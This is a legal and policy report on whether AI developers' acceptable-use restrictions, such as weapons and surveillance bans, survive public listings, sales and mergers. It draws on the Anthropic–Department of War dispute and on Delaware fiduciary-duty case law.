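# Whether AI developers' acceptable-use restrictions survive changes in corporate structure

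## Use restrictions, corporate purposes and the changes that test them

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules restricting how customers may use them. These rules typically forbid generating child sexual abuse material, running scams or designing weapons. Some developers have also written a purpose beyond profit into their founding documents. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, states its mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

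The people who made these commitments may not always control their companies. Two developers sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company whose AI arm makes the Grok models, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Other developers may merge, be sold or go bankrupt. Whether a use restriction survives such an event depends largely on the kind of document that contains it, because documents differ in whom they bind and who can rewrite them.

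### How a list of forbidden uses becomes binding

An acceptable-use policy is a developer's published list of forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) described two ways developers give the policy legal force. A developer that runs its model as an online service writes the policy into its terms of service, which customers accept when they open an account. Anthropic does this for businesses in its *Commercial Terms of Service* and for individuals in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). A developer that releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, has no user accounts to close, so it puts the restrictions into the copyright licence, as Meta did with Llama 2.

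Either way, the user makes the promise to the developer. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the November 2025 consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All six providers made the user solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the rules and reserved the right to suspend or terminate the service for a breach. None accepted liability for what its model produced. All could change the terms, giving the consumer 30 days' notice to accept or leave.

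The developer promises very little in return. Anthropic "may suspend" a business customer who breaks the use policy, but does not have to. Someone harmed by a customer's forbidden use is not a party to the contract and cannot sue under it. Klyman pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policies, but not to enforce them or to forbid any particular use. If a developer deleted its ban on weapons work, the policy would no longer stop its customers from doing that work, and no outsider would have a claim for breach of contract.

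Model cards and technical safeguards resemble use policies but have a different legal standing. A model card is a technical description that a developer publishes with a model. It often lists unsuitable uses, but it is not an enforceable contract. Developers also filter models' outputs and train models to refuse certain requests. These safeguards can stop a forbidden use more directly than a contract can, but they are engineering choices that whoever controls the model can change.

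### What developers had forbidden by 2024

Klyman's survey remains a useful baseline for what the policies covered. Klyman, a researcher at Stanford University, went line by line through the use policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and recorded every distinct prohibition, 127 in total. Anthropic had the most, with 69, followed by Cohere and OpenAI with 46 each. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six.

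All 30 developers forbade illegal content in general terms, but they agreed less on other restrictions. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, while privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Political content appeared in nine, medical advice in eight, and weapons and surveillance in seven each. The seven developers with explicit weapons restrictions were the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI.

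A change of ownership threatens some of these restrictions more than others. More than 40 of the 127 concern content that may already be illegal, and a new owner would keep those to limit its own liability. Sixteen developers forbade customers to use their models to build a competing service, a rule that any profit-minded owner would want. The restrictions most at risk are those that prohibit lawful uses customers would pay for, such as weapons development for a government, some kinds of surveillance, or political campaigning. A general ban on illegal use would not prevent these uses where they are legal.

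The count covers only explicit wording, not enforcement, and a broad policy with few entries may forbid as much as a long one. In a shorter web version of the survey, Klyman noted that weapons manufacturers might negotiate private contracts with a developer whose public policy forbids weapons work, leaving regulators and the public with a false picture. In a later comparison of five providers' terms as of November 2025, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) found prohibitions on developing weapons at Anthropic and OpenAI, but none at Google, DeepSeek or xAI.

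### Four forms of commitment

A posted use policy is one of four forms a commitment about use can take. The developer writes it alone and applies it to everybody.

In a negotiated contract, the developer and one customer, often a government or a large company, agree on terms that may be stricter or looser than the posted ones. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows for limits tailored to certain government customers. Contracts can also restrict the developer, as when it promises an investor or business partner not to supply its AI for a certain use. Such a promise is a covenant, and the other party can enforce it.

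A company's founding legal document, or charter, can state what the company is for beyond profit. These charter purposes tend to be general. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, published wording from Anthropic's incorporation documents. The 2021 version committed the company to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions up to 2024 replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Neither wording mentions weapons or any other use. Founders could be more specific. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a company whose articles of association, as charters are called in many countries, would bar it from developing or deploying weapons.

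A public pledge is a promise made outside any contract, in a blog post, in testimony or to a government. The best-known examples are the voluntary commitments on AI safety that leading developers made to the White House from 2023. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), only the commitment on public reporting gave the public a way to check what the companies had done.

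### Who controls a company, and how control changes

A US company is formed when its founders file a charter, formally a certificate of incorporation, with a state. Many choose Delaware. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, lists Delaware on its cover as the company's state of incorporation. The charter sets out the company's purpose and its classes of shares. Changing it normally requires board approval and a shareholder vote.

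A company's board of directors oversees it and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the directors. A voting share gives its holder a say in those elections and in decisions such as mergers. A company can issue some shares with many votes and others with one or none, so that the founders keep control after selling most of the company. Directors have a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, they must also weigh the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public benefit.

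The use policy is at the bottom of this structure. Staff write it under a chief executive, who answers to the board, which in most companies answers to whoever holds a majority of the votes. A person who gains that majority can therefore replace the directors, have the new directors appoint a new chief executive, and get a different use policy without amending the charter.

Several of the relevant events change only who votes and leave the company intact. In a public listing, the company sells shares on a stock exchange. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, nearly all newly issued. Outside investors then hold part of the company and may press for profit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would spend its first listed years asking them for patience while it burned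 through billions of dollars. Founders can gain control by acquiring shares with extra votes, or lose it by selling them. In a share purchase, a buyer acquires enough shares from existing holders to control the company. The company's contracts, charter and policies continue after any of these events because the company that made them still exists.

Other events transfer the business or change its legal form. In a merger, two companies combine and the surviving one takes over the rights and debts of both, though buyers often arrange the deal so that the target survives as a subsidiary. In an asset sale, the company sells its models, data and customer contracts to a buyer that is a separate legal person with its own charter. A bankruptcy sale is usually an asset sale made under court supervision to pay creditors, and the court can free the assets from many earlier claims. A change of legal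 form, such as a conversion from an ordinary corporation to a public benefit corporation, can leave the owners in place while changing what the directors must consider. Lawyers use the term "change of control" for any event that gives a different person or group the power to decide the company's affairs.

### Four questions, applied to one restriction

Whether a commitment will hold through such an event depends on who is bound by it, who can change it, who can enforce it and whether it passes to a new owner. Developers have put versions of the restriction "no use in fully autonomous weapons" into several forms, and these factors vary considerably among them.

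Anthropic's posted policy forbids users to put weapons on "unmanned or autonomous platforms", as part of a wider ban on weapons work. The company's public pledge is narrower, applying to fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He objected that current models are too unreliable for this and that proper oversight does not yet exist. But he allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, so the pledge could lapse on its own terms as the technology improves. Fortune's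 *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic also limited military use through its contract terms and safeguards built into the models.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the day after Amodei's statement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a flat red line against using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. But the published contract language bars the system from acting to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the ban would seem to shrink if the department dropped that requirement. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. It adds that its models run only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a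 model on the device. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concluded from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong about the contract. The text gives this conclusion some support, because it attaches a date to the department's directive on testing such systems but none to the "law, regulation, or Department policy" on which the ban depends.

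None of the developers' charters discussed here contains the restriction, so the table below uses a hypothetical clause that forbids the company from supplying its models for fully autonomous weapons.

| Form | Who is bound | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Does it pass to a new owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's posted policy | Users, towards Anthropic | Anthropic alone | Anthropic, by limiting or closing accounts | Yes, if the buyer takes over the customer contracts |
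| OpenAI's negotiated contract | The department, towards OpenAI | Both parties by agreement; OpenAI alone can choose not to insist on it | OpenAI, by ending the contract | Yes in a share purchase; in an asset sale it depends on the terms for transfer |
| Supposed charter clause | The company and its directors | The board and shareholders, by vote | Shareholders, in court | It stays with the company; a buyer of the assets alone does not take it on |
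| Amodei's public pledge | Nobody, as a matter of contract | Anthropic's leadership | Nobody under contract; staff, customers and the press can object | No |

A "yes" in the last column offers less security than it seems to. Anthropic may transfer its business customers' contracts to a buyer of substantially all its business. The buyer would then take over both the weapons clause and the right to rewrite it on 30 days' notice.

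## How developers change their own use policies

Anthropic's present management can already rewrite the company's weapons clause on 30 days' notice, and a buyer would have the same power. Developers use this power regularly. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each loosened a restriction on military or political uses without a sale, merger or listing. Those changes are the baseline for judging what a developer does after its ownership changes.

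### Who may change a policy, and with what notice

The amendment clause in Anthropic's business terms lets the company update those terms and its use policy at any time. An update takes effect 30 days after Anthropic posts it or otherwise notifies the customer, or immediately if it responds to a change in the law. Updates do not apply retroactively, and any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. The clause does not limit what an update may contain or require Anthropic to give reasons. A customer who objects can end the contract.

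This notice period gives a company that has built a product on Claude time to adapt if Anthropic forbids what the product does. It offers much less protection when Anthropic loosens a rule, because customers rarely object to a new permission and the people the rule protected are not parties to the contract. Anthropic also keeps its contractual rights even if it does not exercise them, so it can leave a restriction in the text and stop enforcing it without telling anybody.

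OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users promised at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm the user. All other changes, which would ordinarily include loosening a restriction, took effect on posting. Google's 2024 general terms promised reasonable advance notice of material changes, except for new services and urgent situations. Its separate policy on generative AI allowed exceptions to its restrictions where Google thought the public benefit outweighed the harm. Consumer and AI laws also impose some notice duties.

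Meta has less freedom to tighten its rules, because it has distributed its Llama models under a separate licence for each release. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences have no clause allowing Meta to amend them, although the use policy they incorporate is on a web page that Meta controls. Meta can attach a stricter policy to its next model, but it probably could not impose one on people who have already downloaded an older model. Meta can loosen its rules more easily, since a licensor can always permit something its licence forbids.

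SpaceX's AI business had fewer restrictions to loosen. Davidson and colleagues had found no weapons ban in xAI's terms that would require a defence customer to get an exemption.

Large customers can also negotiate their own rules. Anthropic's clause on government customers lets the company "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The policy provides for no outside review of that judgment and does not require Anthropic to publish the tailored terms. A customer can also negotiate a contract that protects it from later changes to the posted policy.

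The tailored terms can differ greatly from the public ones. Anthropic's posted policy forbids using Claude to develop targeting software or manage battlefields. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version for the US Department of War in January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anyone who relied on the posted policy would have misjudged what the US military could do with Claude, the problem Klyman had raised about private contracts.

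### What developers changed in 2024 and 2025

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its use policy's list of forbidden uses, which had also included "weapons development". The revised policy prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Sam Biddle reported the deletion in The Intercept two days later. OpenAI said it had wanted simpler rules that were easier to apply, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

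In practice, the revision allowed military work that involves no weapon, such as logistics, translation and software maintenance. Intelligence analysis that helps to choose a target is harder to classify, and OpenAI would decide whether it amounted to using a weapon. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company before and after the revision, but most of its members had left two months earlier in the dispute over the dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. The case is therefore an imperfect example of unchanged control.

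Meta made an exception to its Llama use policy without changing the policy itself. The policy forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended the offer to allied governments. Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of Meta's votes throughout, so a change of control cannot explain the decision.

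Google and Anthropic also loosened restrictions in 2025. In February, Google withdrew its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. In September, Anthropic narrowed its broad ban on campaign and lobbying content to cover mainly deceptive or disruptive uses. Its current policy bans fabricated statements by candidates, false information about elections and mass automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin, but it does not generally ban honest campaign writing. Anthropic thus loosened one of the restrictions most vulnerable to change under a new owner more than a year before it listed its shares.

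OpenAI merged its product policies into a single list in October 2025. The list forbids developing, buying or using weapons, and it forbids national security or intelligence work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. A developer can allow more uses under an approval rule like this without rewriting it, because each approval is a separate and possibly private decision.

### The two restrictions Anthropic would not drop

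Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is the best-documented case of pressure on a use restriction, because the litigation put the negotiations on record. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not treated Anthropic's use restrictions as a security risk during this period.

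The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing Claude to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

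Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it considered current models unreliable. It objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. It also told the court that removing the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

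The Defense Department held that elected and appointed officials should decide how the military uses a tool, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Justice Department's Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Defense Department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, the department had reason to worry about depending on Claude during an operation.

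The court found it undisputed that the restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, enforce the policy by technical means, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. These facts weaken the claim that Anthropic held a veto over operations. They also show that the restrictions gave others little protection, because compliance depended on the department's willingness to keep its promise.

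### From ultimatum to designation

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

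Amodei published his refusal on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 2 March Michael signed the memorandum that described the company as an unacceptable national security threat, and on 3 March Hegseth formalised the designation. On 4 March Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here".

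A supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive procurement. Congress created one version in 2010 out of concern about foreign attacks on military systems, and defined the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, or degrade it through updates. He also gave two reasons unrelated to sabotage: that Anthropic had insisted on terms that constrained the department beyond what the law required, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

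The government later described a narrower ban than the one Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal update on the case, reports that the Justice Department assured the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. They could also use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

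### Two statutes, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two procurement laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and argued only that a future update might be poisoned.

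On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to the order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

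At the argument in May, two of the three judges accepted that unpredictability might be a risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". But this argument would apply to every large language model, and in San Francisco the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The only remaining issue specific to Anthropic was whether the department trusted it.

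The panel upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quoted the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude presented a national security risk covered by the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job and that he had not exceeded the statute or the Constitution.

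On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that the secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

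Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department may exclude Claude from its own supply chain under the 2018 act, while Judge Lin's decision bars the wider measures. Neither ruling gives Anthropic a right to sell to the department on its own terms. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and her injunction allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. At most, the First Amendment ruling protects a developer from punishment for publicly defending a restriction, but customers who dislike the restriction can still choose another supplier.

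Refusing could cost a developer much of its revenue. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent if the measures took effect again. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement was worth.

### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

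In its agreement with the department, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that became public. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken the business, but the condition attached to OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons gives his criticism some support.

The terms that Google and xAI accepted are less clear. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto. His January order would have required any new contract with those suppliers to include the "any lawful use" clause. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported in June that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems. By September, the department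 had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of uses it considered unsafe, but it could not stop the department from buying similar capabilities from a supplier with looser terms. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of two such suppliers, OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

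### Judging a change that follows a listing or sale

The pressure on Anthropic came from its own government, which was also a customer. The court's account of the negotiations attributes the demand to the department and mentions no shareholder asking the company to give way. Some investors, including Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, joined a brief supporting Anthropic. The company was still private at the time and did not list its shares until nine months after the ultimatum.

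If Anthropic dropped either restriction in 2027, this history would make it harder to identify why. New shareholders might have pushed for the change, but the department's demand, the lost contracts and the litigation all began before those shareholders arrived. Anthropic had also given up most of its other restrictions for the department while its ownership was stable.

A use policy can change at about the same time as a company's structure without one causing the other. OpenAI's merged policy took effect on 29 October 2025, one day after the company completed its change into a public benefit corporation, but a policy covering all of its products would have taken longer than a day to write. Anthropic's current policy forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. That rule took effect in November 2026, the month of the company's listing, but Business Standard's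 *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026) had reported the announcement in October, and it is hard to see what new shareholders would gain from the rule.

Comparison with other developers gives better evidence. If competitors under unchanged ownership loosen the same restriction at about the same time, a common cause such as a government's demand is more likely than a new owner's influence. The new owner is more likely to be responsible if the developer had refused the same request before the sale, if its competitors still refuse, or if board records show that new directors asked for the change. Anthropic's two restrictions suit this test unusually well because the company publicly refused a specific request on a known date, with known consequences. OpenAI's general ban on military use could not be tested this way because OpenAI had deleted it almost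 two years before its restructuring.

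## What directors owe shareholders when a use restriction costs money

Anthropic's refusal put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may usually turn down money on that scale, even if the company is publicly listed, as long as they can rationally connect the restriction to the company's value. The law leaves them equally free to abandon the restriction.

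Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which changes their directors' duties. Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) are ordinary corporations, so their directors can rely only on the general rules.

### How the business judgment rule works

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and courts generally find a breach only when directors were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own or anyone else's.

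In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster distinguished directors' duties from the test courts use to review their decisions. Directors must seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders, but courts usually apply the business judgment rule, which is much more lenient.

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that the directors acted properly. The shareholder can rebut the presumption by showing that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision or depended on somebody who did, that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, or that they acted in bad faith. If the shareholder shows none of these, the court asks only whether the decision had some rational business purpose, not whether it was wise. If the shareholder rebuts the presumption, the directors usually have to prove that the decision was entirely fair to the company.

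Directors rarely have to pay for carelessness alone. Delaware allows a company's charter to waive damages against directors for breaches of the duty of care, and most listed companies have such a clause. The waiver does not cover disloyalty or bad faith.

A dispute at Disney closely parallels a developer's refusal of a government's terms. In March 2022 Disney publicly opposed a Florida bill limiting classroom teaching on sexual orientation and gender identity. Florida's legislature then voted to dissolve the special district through which Disney governed its resort land. Kenneth Simeone, a shareholder, demanded internal records to investigate whether the directors had put their politics ahead of the company.

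In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023), Vice Chancellor Lori Will ruled for Disney. The board held a special meeting before the company changed its position, and the directors could reasonably weigh the risk of political retaliation against damage to morale among employees who wanted Disney to speak. Simeone had no evidence that any director had a conflict of interest. He had to show only a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing to get the records, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law, and he did not meet it.

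A developer's board could defend a ban on weapons work in similar terms. It might expect such work to drive away engineers and other customers, or to bring lawsuits if an unreliable model contributed to a death. Any of these reasons connects the restriction to the company's value, and the board would not have to prove that the savings exceeded the lost revenue.

### What directors cannot say

Directors get into trouble when they disclaim shareholders' interests altogether. The classic example is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford, the majority shareholder, had stopped paying special dividends despite a large surplus. He gave openly charitable reasons, saying he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of the industrial system. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. The court held that a business corporation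 exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford's plan to expand production, because judges are not business experts.

Michigan rulings do not bind Delaware courts, but Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar position in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that ran most classified ads for free. eBay had bought 28.4 percent of the company in 2004 and later launched a competing service. In January 2008 the two men, who held most of the board seats, adopted three measures against eBay: staggered elections for directors, a share issue that cut eBay's stake to 24.9 percent, and a rights plan, or poison pill, which heavily dilutes any shareholder who buys more than a set proportion of the shares.

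Newmark and Buckmaster defended the rights plan as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. The Delaware court rejected that defence, finding that they had acted to punish eBay for competing and had not tried to show that the culture made craigslist more profitable. It also held that directors of a for-profit company may not use a rights plan to defend a strategy that openly rejects the goal of shareholder wealth. Because they had chosen that legal form, Newmark and Buckmaster had to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

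The ruling was narrower than that sentence suggests. According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the court cancelled the rights plan and the share issue but upheld the staggered board. It did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements. The court reviewed the rights plan under enhanced scrutiny, a stricter test for takeover defences that requires directors to prove they faced a real threat and responded reasonably. For everyday decisions under the business judgment rule, the court said it would not question rational judgments about how higher pay, charitable gifts or a particular culture ultimately benefit shareholders.

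A board can refuse a customer today under a use restriction much more easily than it can bind a future owner to that restriction. Newmark and Buckmaster could keep craigslist mostly free while they held control, but they failed when they used a takeover defence to make their preferences outlast their control. A developer's directors would face the same difficulty if they adopted a rights plan solely to keep out a buyer who might sell to the military.

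Listing does not change these duties. In the craigslist opinion, the court quoted an earlier ruling that they apply whether a company is "registered and publicly traded, dark and delisted, or closely held." Listing does add many shareholders who might sue or vote against the board. The court observed that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only shareholders affected, nobody could have objected.

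### Shareholders who want the restriction kept

Shareholders usually cannot force a company to accept a restriction for society's benefit. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most investors own shares in many companies and therefore lose money when one company profits by harming the wider economy. He alleged that Meta had pursued user engagement despite internal evidence that Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. He argued that Meta's directors had a duty to diversified shareholders to consider such harm.

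Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed McRitchie v. Zuckerberg in April 2024. He accepted that the harms companies impose on others are a serious concern, but held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Under that rule, if Meta dropped a use restriction and its value rose, a shareholder could not sue over the harm to the rest of the economy. Laster thought regulation was a better remedy, since a company that disliked strict Delaware rules could incorporate elsewhere.

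He also explained that a company can change the result in advance through its charter, which can limit the company's purpose or forbid it to enter particular lines of business. Directors must then seek value within those limits, and a shareholder can ask a court to declare an act outside them void. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) welcomed both his refusal to compel companies and his explanation of how they can bind themselves. A charter ban on supplying models for autonomous weapons would therefore be much stronger than a posted policy, at least until the board and shareholders voted to amend the charter.

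### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less discretion once they decide to sell control of the company. The leading case began in 1985, when Pantry Pride made a hostile bid for the cosmetics company Revlon. Revlon's board preferred Forstmann Little, a private equity firm that offered $57.25 a share against Pantry Pride's $56.25 and promised to support the price of notes Revlon had issued. In return, the board gave Forstmann rights over valuable assets and other protections that discouraged a higher bid, although Pantry Pride had said it would top any offer.

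In 1986 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the board had breached its duty of loyalty. In Laster's account, the directors had accepted that a sale would give shareholders more than independence would, so they now had to get the best price. They could not accept a lower price to benefit the noteholders.

The same reasoning would apply to a use restriction. Suppose one bidder offers $100 a share in cash and promises to keep a developer's weapons ban, while another offers $105 and plans to drop it. The board could not accept the lower bid just to keep the ban. Its usual argument about long-term value would fail, because shareholders who sell for cash do not share in the company's later success. It could still accept the $100 bid if the other buyer seemed unlikely to obtain financing or regulatory approval.

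The Revlon duty generally applies when shareholders will receive cash, the company will be broken up, or control will pass from dispersed investors to a single owner. It does not apply to an ordinary stock-market listing. It usually does not apply to a merger paid in shares if the combined company will have no controlling shareholder, because the investors keep an interest in its future. A board that does not want to sell may refuse an offer.

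Courts leave directors some choice of method even during a sale. A January 2015 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog reported that the Delaware Supreme Court had reversed an order requiring a company to seek rival bids for 30 days after it signed a merger. Under *Corwin*, a 2015 precedent, a fully informed and uncoerced vote by disinterested shareholders to approve a sale can bring the completed deal back under the business judgment rule. As Brauerman, Antonelli and Boos (2026) explain in *Delaware Chancery Dismisses KnowBe4 Take-Private Challenge*, the Court of Chancery relied on such a vote in May 2026 when it dismissed claims over the $4.6 billion sale of KnowBe4. A developer's shareholders could therefore accept less money from a buyer who promised to keep a restriction, if the board told them what they were giving up.

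In some AI deals, the buyer acquires a company's technology and staff but not the company itself. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* reports a suit by two former shareholders of Groq, an AI chip company. They allege that its directors transferred Groq's technology and engineers to Nvidia for roughly $20 billion without a shareholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price. If such deals escape the Revlon duty to seek the best price, directors would have more room to favour a buyer for other reasons, but shareholders would lose their vote on that choice.

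### When ignoring misuse becomes disloyal

A restriction on unlawful use has firmer legal support, because directors may not pursue profit by knowingly breaking the law. Laster wrote that treating legal penalties as just another cost "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law." A board could not defend lifting a ban on illegal content by showing that the extra revenue exceeded the expected fines.

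Directors also have a duty to watch for lawbreaking inside the company. The Court of Chancery set out this duty in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had made improper payments to doctors. Directors are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to the board, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Jennifer Arlen wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2022 that directors face the threat of personal liability for deliberate breach, so a poor response to a warning is not enough to make them liable.

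Oversight claims were long very hard to win, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them somewhat easier to bring. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. Lawyers at Davis Polk wrote in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the decision might help shareholders in later oversight cases.

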